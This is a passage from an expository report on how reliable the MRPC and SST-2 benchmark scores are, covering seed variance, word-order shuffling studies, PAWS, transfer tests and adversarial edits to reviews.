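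The standard deviation across runs, which is the typical distance from the average, was 6.1 points on MRPC and 0.28 points on SST-2. Each MRPC run was scored by the mean of accuracy and F1. Training failed in some of the MRPC runs, and the model ended up almost always giving the more common answer, which scores about 75 on this measure. The scores therefore form two clusters, one for failed runs and one for successful ones, and the distance between them accounts for much of the 6.1 points. SST-2 has 18 times as much training data, and its runs did not fail in this way.

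Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, give a better idea of the variation among successful runs. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor of BERT, with five seeds per task and scored it on the development sets. Its accuracy on MRPC averaged 90.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.93 points. (They label this figure a variance, but their formula takes the square root.) On QQP the standard deviation was only 0.07 points. Five runs give a rough estimate, but if the MRPC figure is about right, two runs of the same model on that task will often differ by a point or more.

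Reporting only the best run makes this variation look like an improvement. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 is 1.87 above it. With Zhou and colleagues' figures, a method that averages 90.3% would have an average best score of 91.4% over five runs or 92.1% over 20. A team that ran its new method 20 times and the old method once could report a gain of almost two points even if the methods were equally good.

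Dodge and colleagues' best BERT run reached 95.1% on SST-2, while earlier papers had reported 92.5% and 93.2% for the same model. On MRPC, their best run scored 91.4, compared with 88.0 and 90.7 in earlier papers. They pointed out that the MRPC score put BERT ahead of three newer models, including RoBERTa with 90.9.

The MRPC comparison is probably less favourable to BERT than it looks. Zhou and colleagues treat RoBERTa's published score as accuracy, while Dodge and colleagues' 91.4 is the mean of accuracy and F1, which is usually higher than accuracy alone. On the development set, a mean of 91.4 corresponds to an accuracy of about 90%, which would put BERT slightly behind RoBERTa. The SST-2 scores are all accuracies, so this difference in metrics doesn't affect the gain of about two points there.

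All of these are also development scores, and picking the best of hundreds of runs on only 408 pairs inflates them.

### How researchers use MRPC and SST-2 now

Recent papers mostly use the two tasks to compare fine-tuning methods rather than to rank the strongest models. They most often start from LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the pretrained model's parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. This takes much less memory than training the whole model. Researchers have proposed dozens of variants of LoRA.

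*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 methods, including plain LoRA, on all nine GLUE tasks with the smaller version of RoBERTa, trying each method at seven learning rates. The learning rate determines how far each training step moves the parameters, and on MRPC it affected scores far more than the choice of method did. At a rate of 0.00001, plain LoRA scored 66.4%, no better than always answering "yes", while a variant called LoRA+ scored 84.8%. At a rate ten times higher, both scored 86.58%. A paper that tested only the lower rate could have reported an 18-point improvement for LoRA+.

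MRPC scores ranged from 84.9% to 87.4% with each method at its best rate. Eleven variants beat plain LoRA, but none by more than 0.8 points, or about 14 pairs. He and colleagues used a single random seed. If all 20 methods were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.65 points, the gap between best and worst would typically be about this large. The MRPC results therefore give little reason to prefer any of the 20 methods, which fits He and colleagues' broader conclusion that a well-tuned LoRA matches or beats most of its variants.

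Other recent papers do repeat their runs. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) compares three versions of a model by their average score on seven GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks, with two fine-tuning seeds. Changing the seed moved the scores by 0.37 to 0.58 points, while the versions differed by at most 0.31 points under either seed. One version led with both seeds, but the other two swapped places.

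*LoRA-Diffusion* (2026) compares five fine-tuning methods on SST-2, MRPC and QNLI with five seeds each. The repeated runs do not make up for its unusual measure, which is how often the model fills in a hidden label word correctly. Three of the methods reach 100% on MRPC by this measure. The best leaderboard systems match only 92.6% of MRPC's labels, so a perfect score is not credible as a measure of paraphrase judgement. The paper warns against reading the perfect scores as a sign that the task is exhausted.

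### Which differences mean something

The gains between generations of models are too large to be due to chance. BERT beat Ji and Eisenstein's system by 5.0 points, or about 86 pairs. That is almost four standard errors, even ignoring that both systems answered the same pairs. The best system of May 2020 beat BERT by another 6.6 points. These models also improved on most of the other GLUE tasks, which chance variation on one small test set can't explain.

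A one-point gain on MRPC amounts to 17 pairs, and it passes McNemar's test only if the two systems differ on no more than 75 pairs. The test compares only two particular trained models. To show that one method is better than another, researchers would also have to repeat the training with several seeds, give both methods the same number of attempts and tune both equally well. Most one-point gains on MRPC lack that evidence. On SST-2, a one-point gain is just about detectable between strong systems, partly because results vary less between seeds than on MRPC. On QQP, one point is about 3,900 question pairs and is very unlikely to be due to chance.

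Near the top of the MRPC leaderboard, even a gain that isn't due to chance may come from matching doubtful labels, such as those that contradicted the crowdworkers' unanimous votes, rather than from judging meaning better.

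## Experiments on word overlap and word order

Two sentences that report the same news usually share many words, so a system could match many of MRPC's labels just by counting shared words. To measure this, researchers have scored methods that only compare strings of text, and have scrambled the words a language model reads to see how much its accuracy falls.

### String comparison on MRPC

Machine translation metrics compare a system's translation with a human one, which amounts to checking whether one paraphrases the other. In *Re-examining Machine Translation Metrics for Paraphrase Identification*, Madnani, Tetreault and Chodorow (2012) trained a classifier on MRPC with eight of these metrics as its only inputs.

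Three of the eight metrics use only the surface of the text. BLEU measures how many of the words and short word sequences in one sentence also appear in the other. NIST is similar but gives more weight to rare sequences. TER counts the edits needed to turn one sentence into the other.

| Method | Accuracy | F1 | Non-equivalent pairs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-yes | 66.5 | 79.9 | 0% |
| BLEU | 72.3 | 80.9 | 41% |
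| BLEU, NIST and TER | 74.1 | 81.5 | 51% |
| All eight measures | 77.4 | 84.1 | 53% |
| GLUE's strongest baseline, 2018 | 78.0 | 84.4 | 55% |
| BERT | 85.4 | 89.3 | 73% |

The last column is calculated from the published accuracy and F1. Together, the eight measures came within about ten pairs of the neural network that was GLUE's strongest baseline six years later. However, METEOR and TERp also match synonyms and known paraphrases, and SEPIA analyses grammatical structure, so the 74.1% from BLEU, NIST and TER is a better estimate of what string comparison can do alone.

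BERT's 85.4% is well above either figure, and nearly all of its advantage is on the non-equivalent pairs.

Madnani and colleagues also examined 100 pairs that none of their systems had classified correctly. One common cause of error was overlap in secondary material. In one pair, both sentences attribute a statement about a coach to Gyorgy Heizler, head of the local disaster unit. One says the coach was carrying 38 passengers, and the other says its driver had ignored red stop lights. The sentences report different facts, and most of the words they share identify the speaker.

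Theron measured the correlation between the number of words a pair shares and its label. It was 0.33 on MRPC and 0.21 on QQP, so this count alone accounts for about 11% of the variation in MRPC's labels and 4% in QQP's. MRPC's filters removed pairs with fewer than three words in common, which probably weakens the correlation there.

Classifiers that combined shared words with other surface features, such as sentence length, character edits and shared synonyms, reached an AUROC of about 0.8. Theron gives only this rounded figure and does not say whether the classifiers were tested on pairs outside the training data, so it may be too high.

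### Word overlap on MRPC and PAWS-Wiki

MRPC rewards word overlap partly because its equivalent pairs tend to share more words than its non-equivalent ones. PAWS-Wiki, a set of Wikipedia sentence pairs, was built to remove this clue, so its non-paraphrases also share nearly all their words. *Do LLMs Understand Context?* (Arumugam, Nallaretnam and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on 400 equivalent and 400 non-equivalent pairs from each dataset.

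ROUGE-1 measures the overlap in single words and ignores their order. ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appears in both sentences in the same order, allowing gaps. MiniLM and Sentence-T5 are neural encoders, which turn each sentence into a list of numbers so that a program can measure how close two sentences are.

| Method | MRPC: AUROC | MRPC: best F1 | PAWS-Wiki: AUROC | PAWS-Wiki: best F1 |
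|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-yes | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.784 | 0.745 | 0.490 | 0.678 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.760 | 0.729 | 0.807 | 0.735 |
| MiniLM | 0.748 | 0.723 | 0.638 | 0.687 |
| Sentence-T5 | 0.816 | 0.765 | 0.668 | 0.674 |

On MRPC, ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, ranked the pairs better than MiniLM did and almost as well as Sentence-T5. With 400 pairs of each kind, an AUROC near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.015, so the gap of 0.032 between ROUGE-1 and Sentence-T5 is small. On PAWS-Wiki, ROUGE-1 did no better than chance.

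The F1 scores make the methods look better than they are. Arumugam and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each method its highest F1 on the same pairs used to score it. A low enough threshold labels every pair a paraphrase, which earns 0.667 on balanced data, so no method could score lower than that. Sentence-T5's 0.674 on PAWS-Wiki is close to that minimum.

Although ROUGE-L is a simple string measure, it had the highest AUROC on PAWS-Wiki of all the methods compared. One non-equivalent pair shows why word order helps. In the first sentence, the tennis player Renzo Furlan beats Thomas Johansson, and in the second, Johansson beats Furlan by the same score. ROUGE-1 gives the pair a perfect 1.00 and Sentence-T5 gives it 0.99, but ROUGE-L gives it only 0.69.

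These results don't apply directly to a fine-tuned BERT, because the encoders condense each sentence separately, while BERT processes both together and can compare them word by word.

### Shuffling one sentence

To find out whether fine-tuned models use word order, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, scrambled sentences that the models had already classified correctly. They used BERT and two of its successors, RoBERTa and ALBERT, each fine-tuned on normal text, and proceeded in four steps:

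1. They took development-set items in which the text to be scrambled was a single sentence of more than three words.
2. They kept only the items that the model had labelled correctly.
3. They discarded items at random from the larger class until the two classes were equal in size.
4. They put the words of one sentence in random order, leaving the final punctuation in place, and ran the model again. For MRPC and QQP they scrambled the first sentence of each pair.

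They repeated the scrambling ten times and averaged the results over the three models. In other versions they moved groups of two or three adjacent words as units, or swapped only two nouns.

| Task | Words shuffled | Groups of three shuffled | Two nouns swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 50.7% | 56.4% | 71.8% |
| RTE | 75.7% | 85.2% | 85.9% |
| QQP | 83.2% | 89.0% | 86.9% |
| MRPC | 83.9% | 89.4% | 96.5% |
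| SST-2 | 84.0% | 90.6% | 97.8% |
| QNLI | 89.4% | 95.3% | 94.3% |

The table gives the share of correct answers that stayed the same after shuffling. When the words were fully shuffled, this share was between 75% and 90% on every task except CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical. On STS-B, where the model outputs a similarity score, the Spearman correlation with human scores fell only from 89.7 to 87.8.

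A model that treated every scrambled sentence as nonsense would label all the MRPC pairs "not equivalent" and still be correct on half of them, so the lowest accuracy to expect is 50%. But the MRPC models changed their answers on only 16% of pairs. Even if all of these were equivalent pairs, the models still labelled about two thirds of the equivalent pairs "equivalent" when one sentence was scrambled.

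The 84% for MRPC is imprecise, because only about 200 pairs remained after the filtering, which gives a margin of about five points either way. It also sounds more impressive than it is. The three models had an average accuracy of 87% on the development set, and 84% of that is about 73%. Always answering "yes" gets 68.4% there. (Shuffling will also have corrected a few wrong answers, so the true accuracy would be somewhat higher than 73%.)

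Pham and colleagues found part of the mechanism in RoBERTa's attention heads, the components that link each word to other words in the input. Three heads accounted for 83% of the matching between similar words across the two texts, whatever their order, on MRPC and 76% on QQP. In a second experiment, reported only for QNLI, switching off 15 word-matching heads reduced accuracy on the selected items from 100% to 75.5%, while switching off 15 random heads reduced it only to 97%.

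### What a scrambled sentence still tells a reader

Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, got similar results with RoBERTa on the full development sets. The model kept its original label for 80.4% of MRPC pairs, 88.4% of QQP pairs and 84.8% of SST-2 sentences after the words were shuffled. In another test, they replaced one sentence of each pair with the other sentence's words in alphabetical order. RoBERTa classified the resulting pair as a paraphrase in 96.8% of MRPC cases and 93.5% of QQP cases. It also classified every MRPC pair as a paraphrase when the second "sentence" was a single word copied from the first.

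Crowdworkers judged about 94% of the shuffled sentences incomprehensible. Gupta and colleagues argue that such inputs have no correct label, so a reliable model should answer at random and with low confidence. RoBERTa was instead highly confident, averaging 98% on the altered MRPC pairs.

This is a fair criticism of the models' reliability, but weaker evidence about their understanding. The models had to choose between two labels, and they had not been trained on scrambled text or taught how to handle it. Scrambled sentences also still contain information. One MRPC pair in Pham and colleagues' paper reports a governor's statement that a decision was "not based on any one event". Anyone who saw those words in random order next to the intact second sentence could guess that the two matched. Gupta and colleagues also found that models could learn to recognise meaningless input without losing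 accuracy on normal sentences.

### Sentiment keywords in SST-2

Word order matters even less when one word is enough to indicate the answer. Pham and colleagues investigated this with LIME, which hides words at random to estimate how much each one contributes to the model's answer. They took 523 SST-2 sentences for which RoBERTa had labelled all five scrambled versions correctly, and looked up each sentence's most important word in a dictionary of positive and negative words.

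The dictionary contained 300 of these words. The review was positive in all 174 cases where the word was positive, as with "thrilling", and negative in 119 of the 126 cases where it was negative. With a larger dictionary that covered 413 of the words, the review was positive in 86% of the cases where the word was positive.

Pham and colleagues conclude that a single word is enough to predict at least 60% of the development set's labels. Their counts directly support only 34%, since 293 of the set's 872 sentences matched. LIME also chose each word using the model's answer, which was correct for all 523 sentences, so the chosen word was likely to agree with the label. Someone with only the dictionary would first have to decide which word to look up, which is most of the task when a review calls a plot dull and its star superb.

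The shuffling result for SST-2 does not depend on this analysis, and it fits the earlier success of word-counting methods on film reviews.

### Putting the words back in order

A scrambled sentence often has only one sensible arrangement, so a system that knows English could restore it. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that does this with GPT-2, a language model that estimates the probability of text. The program starts from a random order, cuts the sentence into a few pieces and rearranges them. It keeps a new arrangement if GPT-2 rates it as more probable, and stops when it finds no further improvement.

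They then tested BERT, fine-tuned on normal text, on three versions of GLUE's development sets. They scrambled both sentences of each pair, unlike Pham and colleagues.

| Task and measure | Original order | Random order | Restored order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC, accuracy | 83.6 | 73.1 | 81.0 |
| MRPC, F1 | 88.0 | 81.8 | 86.1 |
| QQP, mean of accuracy and F1 | 89.0 | 73.3 | 86.7 |
| SST-2, accuracy | 91.9 | 80.7 | 86.0 |
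| STS-B, Pearson correlation | 88.3 | 82.1 | 87.8 |

On this MRPC set, always answering "yes" gives an accuracy of 68.4% and an F1 of 81.2. Scrambling both sentences therefore removed about two thirds of BERT's lead over this baseline in accuracy and nearly all of its lead in F1. BERT relies on word order when it judges MRPC pairs, even if much of the drop occurs because scrambled text doesn't look normal.

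Restoring the word order brought back most of the accuracy. Whitammer and colleagues say that the words alone explain 97% of the performance on MRPC and QQP, but the MRPC figure includes the accuracy a system would get by always answering "yes". The restored sentences recover about 83% of BERT's lead over that baseline. A system that never sees the original order can therefore do nearly as well as BERT on MRPC if it has learned from other text how words are usually ordered in English sentences.

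The program finds the most probable sentence, which may not be the one the writer meant. For example, in one Wikipedia sentence an essay by Mao Zedong furthered Marx and Lenin's thesis, but in the restored version an essay by Marx and Lenin furthered Mao's. Such mistakes would matter a great deal in a test of who did what to whom, but they seldom change the answer on MRPC.

### Pretraining on shuffled text

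Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, removed word order earlier, during pretraining. They moved every word in each sentence of a corpus of books and Wikipedia to a different position, pretrained RoBERTa on the result, and then fine-tuned it on normal sentences. They also trained a version without position embeddings, the numbers that encode each word's position. This version receives a sentence as an unordered collection of words in both pretraining and fine-tuning.

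| Pretraining | MRPC | QQP | SST-2 | PAWS-Wiki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal text | 89.1 | 91.3 | 93.8 | 94.5 |
| Words shuffled within each sentence | 86.1 | about 91 | 90.4 | 89.7 |
| Normal text, no position embeddings | 72.8 | 87.8 | 83.2 | 57.2 |
| None | 70.3 | 81.5 | 82.0 | 56.6 |

Shuffling the pretraining text lowered development-set accuracy by only about three points on MRPC and SST-2, and by almost nothing on QQP. Most of what the model gained from pretraining must therefore have come from learning which words occur together.

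Few of QQP's labels can depend on word order. The most direct evidence comes from the version without position embeddings, which scored 87.8%, only 3.5 points below the normal model, even though it cannot distinguish "Can a dog catch a cold from a man?" from "Can a man catch a cold from a dog?"

Its low score on MRPC, 72.8%, doesn't show that the task requires word order. Predicting a missing word is much harder without knowing where the gap is, so this version probably learned little from pretraining, and it scored barely higher on MRPC than a model with no pretraining. MRPC's training set is too small to make up for poor pretraining, whereas QQP's is large enough to do so.

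Shuffled pretraining may cause only small losses because the tasks do not need word order, or because the models learn what they need of it from the normal sentences used in fine-tuning. Sinha and colleagues tested this by shuffling the fine-tuning data as well and evaluating on normal text. Accuracy hardly changed on QQP but fell noticeably on MRPC and SST-2, though models could still exceed 80% on those two tasks. The first explanation therefore fits QQP best, while on MRPC and SST-2 the models also learned something about word order during fine-tuning.

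### Traces of word order in the shuffled models

In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) replied that shuffled pretraining had not removed all information about order. They gave normal sentences to the same models and trained a simple classifier to predict which of two words came first from the models' internal representations of them. With 2,000 training examples, the classifier was right 81.5% of the time for the normal model, 66% for the one pretrained on shuffled text and 50%, or chance, for the one without position embeddings.

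Abdou and colleagues found that models trained on shuffled text still had some information about the original word order, and they traced part of this to the way the text had been shuffled. RoBERTa splits rarer words into pieces. Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words before this split, so the pieces of each word stayed together in the right order and gave the model examples of meaningful sequences. In short sentences, some neighbouring words also stayed together by chance.

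The effect of shuffled pretraining also depended on the test. Scores fell by an average of 3.3 points on GLUE, excluding CoLA, but by 8.1 points on a group of harder tasks, most of them from SuperGLUE. On WinoGrande, where a model has to work out which of two people or things a sentence refers to, accuracy fell from 62.9% to 55.7%, where chance is 50%. Ravishankar and colleagues give the example "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him". To work out who "he" is, a reader has to know who explained the theory to whom, which English indicates only through word order.

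### Unnecessary for the test or unused by the model

A high score on shuffled sentences shows that a test seldom requires word order, but not that the model is unable to use it. The same three pretrained models kept 84% of their correct answers on MRPC after shuffling but only 51% on CoLA, because they labelled most of the shuffled CoLA sentences unacceptable. This is clear evidence that they can detect scrambled word order when their training examples require it.

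After fine-tuning on MRPC, however, the models made little use of this ability when a change of order altered the meaning. Swapping two nouns usually leaves a grammatical sentence that means something else, so the correct answer for an equivalent pair should often change to "not equivalent". Yet Pham and colleagues' models kept 96.5% of their answers, so they can have changed their answers on at most 7% of the equivalent pairs. Some swaps preserve the meaning, as in "cats and dogs", but surely not more than nine in ten. MRPC contains hardly any pairs in which a change of word order alters the meaning, so neither its training set nor its test set penalises a model for misjudging them.

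Pham and colleagues also tried to make RoBERTa more sensitive to word order. Before fine-tuning it on each task, they trained it to tell real sentences from copies with two words swapped. The share of correct MRPC answers that stayed the same when the words were shuffled then fell from 84% to 73%, with similar falls on QQP and SST-2. Accuracy on the normal MRPC development set rose from 87.25% to an average of 87.31%, a gain equivalent to about a quarter of one sentence pair.

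## Tests on harder and different examples

It is hard to tell from MRPC scores whether a fine-tuned model would notice a change of word order that alters the meaning. To find out, researchers have written sentence pairs that share nearly all their words but differ in meaning, and others that mean the same but are worded differently. They have also tested classifiers on datasets they were not trained on, and edited film reviews to see whether sentiment models still label them correctly.

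### Same words, different meanings

"Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" contain the same words but describe flights in opposite directions. Pairs with the same words but different meanings are rare in ordinary paraphrase data. In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) found only about 1,000 pairs in QQP whose two questions contain the same words, and 80% of these are paraphrases. A model trained on QQP will therefore usually be right if it labels every pair with the same words a duplicate.

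PAWS stands for Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling. The researchers built it from Quora questions and Wikipedia sentences in four steps:

1. A program tagged each word by its type and rearranged the sentence so that, for example, only a place name could take the position of a place name. A language model picked the most natural result. Only about 3% of the sentences gave a usable one.
2. Annotators read each new sentence without seeing the original, and accepted it, corrected it or rejected it. About 88% survived.
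3. Because swapping words usually changes the meaning, the researchers also needed paraphrases. They translated Wikipedia sentences into German and back, and kept versions that had nearly the same words as the original, often in a different order.
4. Five people judged whether each pair was a paraphrase. The experiments used only pairs on which at least four of them agreed.

The judges rejected 67% of the swapped Quora pairs and 88% of the swapped Wikipedia pairs, but accepted about 95% of the back-translated ones. The collection has 108,463 pairs, with 12,665 from Quora and 65,401 from Wikipedia. The other 30,397 are swapped Wikipedia pairs for training only.

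The table gives the accuracy of five of the six models that Zhang and colleagues tested. DecAtt compares the words of one sentence with those of the other but ignores their positions. DIIN compares short sequences of words.

| Model | Trained and tested on QQP | Trained on QQP, tested on PAWS (Quora) | Trained on QQP and PAWS, tested on PAWS (Quora) | Trained and tested on PAWS (Wikipedia) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
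| Bag of words | 83.2 | 29.0 | 30.0 | 55.8 |
| BiLSTM | 86.3 | 34.8 | 57.6 | 71.1 |
| DecAtt | 87.8 | 33.3 | 67.4 | 57.1 |
| DIIN | 89.2 | 32.8 | 83.8 | 88.6 |
| BERT | 90.5 | 33.5 | 85.0 | 90.4 |

Every model trained only on QQP had an accuracy below 40% on the Quora pairs, which is worse than random guessing. About 31% of these pairs are paraphrases, so the models did little better than a system that always answers "yes". Changing the threshold would not have made BERT much better at identifying paraphrases, because its area under the precision-recall curve was 35%, compared with about 31% for a random ranking.

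### Missing examples or missing ability

BERT's failure came from its training data. Adding about 12,000 PAWS examples to that data raised the same pretrained network's accuracy on PAWS by 51.5 points and left its accuracy on QQP at 90.5%. The network was able to use word order, but the QQP training examples rarely required it.

The simpler models were also limited by their design. The bag-of-words model gained one point from the same examples. On the Wikipedia pairs it did no better than always answering "no", which gives 55.8%, and DecAtt did barely better than that. When Zhang and colleagues gave DecAtt word representations that depended on the rest of the sentence, its accuracy rose from 57.1% to 68.6%. Sinha and colleagues' version of RoBERTa without position information had a similar problem. Large-scale pretraining was not essential, though. DIIN has 590,000 parameters and BERT has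 more than 100 million, yet DIIN came within two points of BERT on both sets.

Some of the improvement may have little to do with meaning. Swapped sentences appear mostly in negative pairs, so a model could get some labels right by recognising that a sentence sounds slightly odd. Zhang and colleagues' cross-domain results partly test this. Training DIIN on PAWS pairs from Quora raised its area under the precision-recall curve on the Wikipedia pairs from 46.0 to 70.5, compared with 92.9 after training on Wikipedia pairs. About half of the possible gain carried over from questions to encyclopedia sentences. But the same program swapped the words in both sets, so a better test is to try a PAWS-trained model on data made in a different way.

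### PAWS-trained models on other data

Michail, Clematide and Opitz (*PARAPHRASUS*, 2024) fine-tuned XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, on the English Wikipedia part of PAWS. They tested it on ten datasets, several of which they had converted from other tasks, and measured the share of wrong answers.

| Test data | Correct answer | Error |
|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X, a multilingual PAWS test | Mixed | 15.2% |
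| MRPC | Mixed | 33.4% |
| Very similar pairs from STS-B (scores 4 to 5), newly labelled | Mixed | 54.1% |
| Less similar pairs from STS-B (scores 0 to 3) | Always "no" | 46.6% |
| Equivalent sentences from a manual for annotating meaning | Always "yes" | 31.4% |

On MRPC, the model did about as well as always answering "yes", which is wrong on 33% of the pairs. On the very similar STS-B pairs, it did much worse than always answering "no", which is wrong on 32%. Two people who labelled those pairs separately agreed with a kappa of 0.63, but the model's agreement with either of them was close to zero.

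PAWS has a stricter standard than MRPC, but that alone can't explain these results. An overly strict model would wrongly reject paraphrases but seldom accept non-paraphrases. XLM-R accepted nearly half of the clearly different STS-B pairs. It also rejected almost a third of the equivalent pairs, including some that differ only in grammar, such as "desires" in one sentence and "has a desire" in the other.

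Michail and colleagues suspected that the training data was too uniformly difficult. Even the negative pairs in PAWS share nearly all their words, so it contains no pairs of sentences that are plainly about different things. They replaced the second sentence in some of the negative pairs with a random one. With a quarter of the negatives replaced, the average error across the benchmark fell from 27.5% to 26.3%, a small gain given the considerable variation they had seen between random seeds. With three quarters replaced, the error rose to 36.8%, and the model classified 85% of the less similar STS-B pairs as paraphrases.

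That last figure seems to reflect the reverse of the QQP problem. A model trained mostly on easy negatives can do well in training by accepting anything roughly on topic, while one trained only on near-copy negatives gets no practice at rejecting other kinds. Michail and colleagues also tried replacing the PAWS labels with those of a large language model, but this increased the error, and they had no definite explanation for the poor transfer.

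### Same meaning, different wording

The Adversarial Paraphrasing Task does the opposite of PAWS and collects paraphrases that look dissimilar. Nighojkar and Licato (2021), in *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task*, define two sentences as paraphrases if and only if each entails the other. Dolan and Brockett had relaxed this strict definition for MRPC.

They showed crowdworkers a sentence, either from MRPC or from a collection of translated text, and asked for one with the same meaning and as different a structure as possible. A worker could revise the sentence and check its value before submitting it. The payment in dollars was:

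reward = m / (1 + e^(5 × similarity))²

Here m is 1 if the sentences entail each other and 0 if they don't. BLEURT, a program trained on human ratings, gave the similarity score, which usually lies between -2.2 and 1.1. Workers earned 25 cents for an equivalent sentence with a similarity of 0, 99 cents for one with a similarity of -1, and nothing for one above 0.5. They made 5,007 attempts. In 65% of these the sentences entailed each other, and in 53% they were also dissimilar enough to earn a reward.

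Nighojkar and Licato then tested a RoBERTa model that they had fine-tuned on paraphrases from Twitter. Its Matthews correlation was 0.36 on MRPC's test set and 0.22 on all the workers' attempts. On those attempts, its F1 of 0.746 was below the 0.784 that they list for "random" prediction, which is actually the score for always answering "yes". Adding 3,746 of the workers' pairs to the training data raised the Matthews correlation on the remaining pairs from 0.22 to 0.44. About 138,000 machine-written pairs raised it further, to 0.53.

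The labels are the weak point because no person checked them. Another RoBERTa model, trained on entailment data, classified whether the sentences entailed each other. It labeled "Fracture a leg!" as equivalent to "Break a leg!". It rejected a pair in which one sentence said "Fort Lauderdale" and the other "Fort Lauderdale, Florida", apparently because it did not connect the city with the state. It also labeled "The insurance will start in two years" as equivalent to a sentence saying that coverage "would begin" two years later, although that coverage may have begun long ago.

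BLEURT does not simply count shared words either, since it gave a score of -0.87 to "Treatment successful." and a misspelt version of "The treatment was successful." The rewarded pairs are those that the entailment model labelled equivalent and BLEURT gave a low score, and some of them will be cases where the entailment model was wrong. A classifier trained on these labels can improve its score by learning that model's mistakes, much as BERT could learn the habits of MRPC's raters. The low initial score is still evidence that existing paraphrase data prepares a classifier poorly for unusual rewordings, but the size of the later gain is hard to interpret.

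### GLUE's diagnostic set

GLUE includes a small, hand-labelled test of entailment in both directions. Wang and colleagues took sentences from news, Reddit, Wikipedia and academic papers and made small edits to create pairs that test a particular feature, such as negation, a word like "all", or a fact about the world. They labelled each pair twice, once with each sentence as the premise. Of the resulting 1,100 items, 42% are entailments, 23% are contradictions and 35% are neither.

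In one pair, the first sentence says the timing of a meeting "has not been set" and the second says it "has not been considered". If nobody has considered the timing, nobody has set it, but the reverse doesn't follow. Without the "not", the first sentence would entail the second instead. In 2018, models that compared the two sentences word by word tended to get the direction of entailment wrong in cases like this.

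The score is R3, a version of Matthews correlation for three labels. Six language researchers each labelled 50 of the pairs and averaged 0.80. The best 2018 baseline scored 0.28, and the best systems of mid-2019 reached 0.42. According to *SuperGLUE*, those systems had improved on double negation but were still doing badly with "or" and with reversals like the one in the meeting example. The human average comes from a small sample, and because the annotators were specialists, it is a more demanding standard than the crowdworkers' scores on MRPC.

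The diagnostic set provides little direct evidence about performance on MRPC, because each system labels it with the classifier it trained on MNLI, the large entailment task. The MRPC classifier is usually a separately fine-tuned copy of the same pretrained model and never processes these sentences, so a system could have an excellent MRPC classifier and a poor MNLI one, or the reverse. The double labels would make a more direct test easy to build, since a pair is strictly equivalent exactly when both of its labels are "entailment". MRPC's standard is looser, so to do well, a classifier trained on it would have to apply a stricter standard than the one used to label its training examples.

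### From one dataset to another

Transfer tests use existing datasets instead of artificial sentences. In *GLUE-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned models on GLUE's training sets, then tested them without further training on other datasets for the same kind of task. Models trained on MRPC were tested on pairs from QQP and Twitter, and models trained on QQP were tested on pairs from MRPC and Twitter. Models trained on SST-2 were tested on reviews from IMDb, Yelp, Amazon and the Indian retailer Flipkart.

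| Model and training task | GLUE development set | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-large, MRPC | 92.6 | 70.0 |
| ELECTRA-large, QQP | 89.8 | 77.2 |
| ELECTRA-large, SST-2 | 97.3 | 94.7 |
| BERT-base, MRPC | 89.4 | 61.8 |
| BERT-base, QQP | 89.4 | 67.5 |
| BERT-base, SST-2 | 92.9 | 89.4 |

ELECTRA, a later model than BERT, had the best average in the study. Each paraphrase score is the mean of accuracy and F1, and the SST-2 scores are accuracies.

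Sentiment classification transferred well. ELECTRA lost less than three points on the new reviews and still outscored the human annotators, who got 92.4% after seeing a few examples from SST-2. But the new texts are also reviews, and people use many of the same words to praise or complain about films, restaurants and telephones.

Paraphrase judgements transferred much less well, and ELECTRA trained on MRPC lost 23 points. Part of this loss comes from the different share of positive pairs in the two datasets. About 37% of QQP's pairs are positive, compared with 68% in MRPC's development set, so even a classifier that kept the same recall on each class would lose roughly six points on this measure.

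Different definitions probably account for some of the rest, since MRPC's raters tolerated added details and Quora's criterion was intent. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) argues that researchers often assume paraphrases are identical in meaning, when many are only similar and carry different amounts of information. A model that had faithfully learned MRPC's standard would therefore disagree with some of QQP's labels. People face the same difficulty, but the human scores don't show how much it matters, because Yang and colleagues call their figures for these two tasks provisional and give 79.3 for MRPC in one table and 84.7 in another. Both MRPC figures are above the best model's 72.7.

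Wahle expects a further gap with text written by machines. MRPC and QQP contain only human writing, which he argues makes them unsuitable for training classifiers to recognise machine-made paraphrases, as a plagiarism checker would need to. He bases this on what the datasets contain rather than on measured performance.

A lead on MRPC's development set also didn't reliably carry over to other paraphrase data. RoBERTa-large beat the much smaller T5-small on MRPC by 92.4 to 89.1, but lost to it on the other data by 65.2 to 71.6. In the scores Yang and colleagues published for the 19 fine-tuned models, the correlation between the two sets of results is about +0.6, so models that did better on MRPC tended to do better on QQP and Twitter, with large exceptions. Their paper wrongly describes this correlation as inverse.

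### Edited film reviews

Sentiment models that transfer well to other reviews may still fail on negation or unusual wording, because such cases may be uncommon in all of these datasets. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), who are not the team that created GLUE, tested this in *Adversarial GLUE* by deliberately altering GLUE's examples. Their benchmark, AdvGLUE, covers SST-2 and QQP but not MRPC. Some edits replace important words with near-synonyms or with typos, such as "fo01ish" for "foolish". Others rephrase the sentence or add irrelevant material such as a web address.

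Large models that had scored well above 90% on SST-2 did far worse on the altered sentences. BERT got 33% right, RoBERTa and ELECTRA each got 59%, T5 got 61% and ALBERT got 67%. On QQP, the six standard models' accuracy ranged from 38% to 63%.

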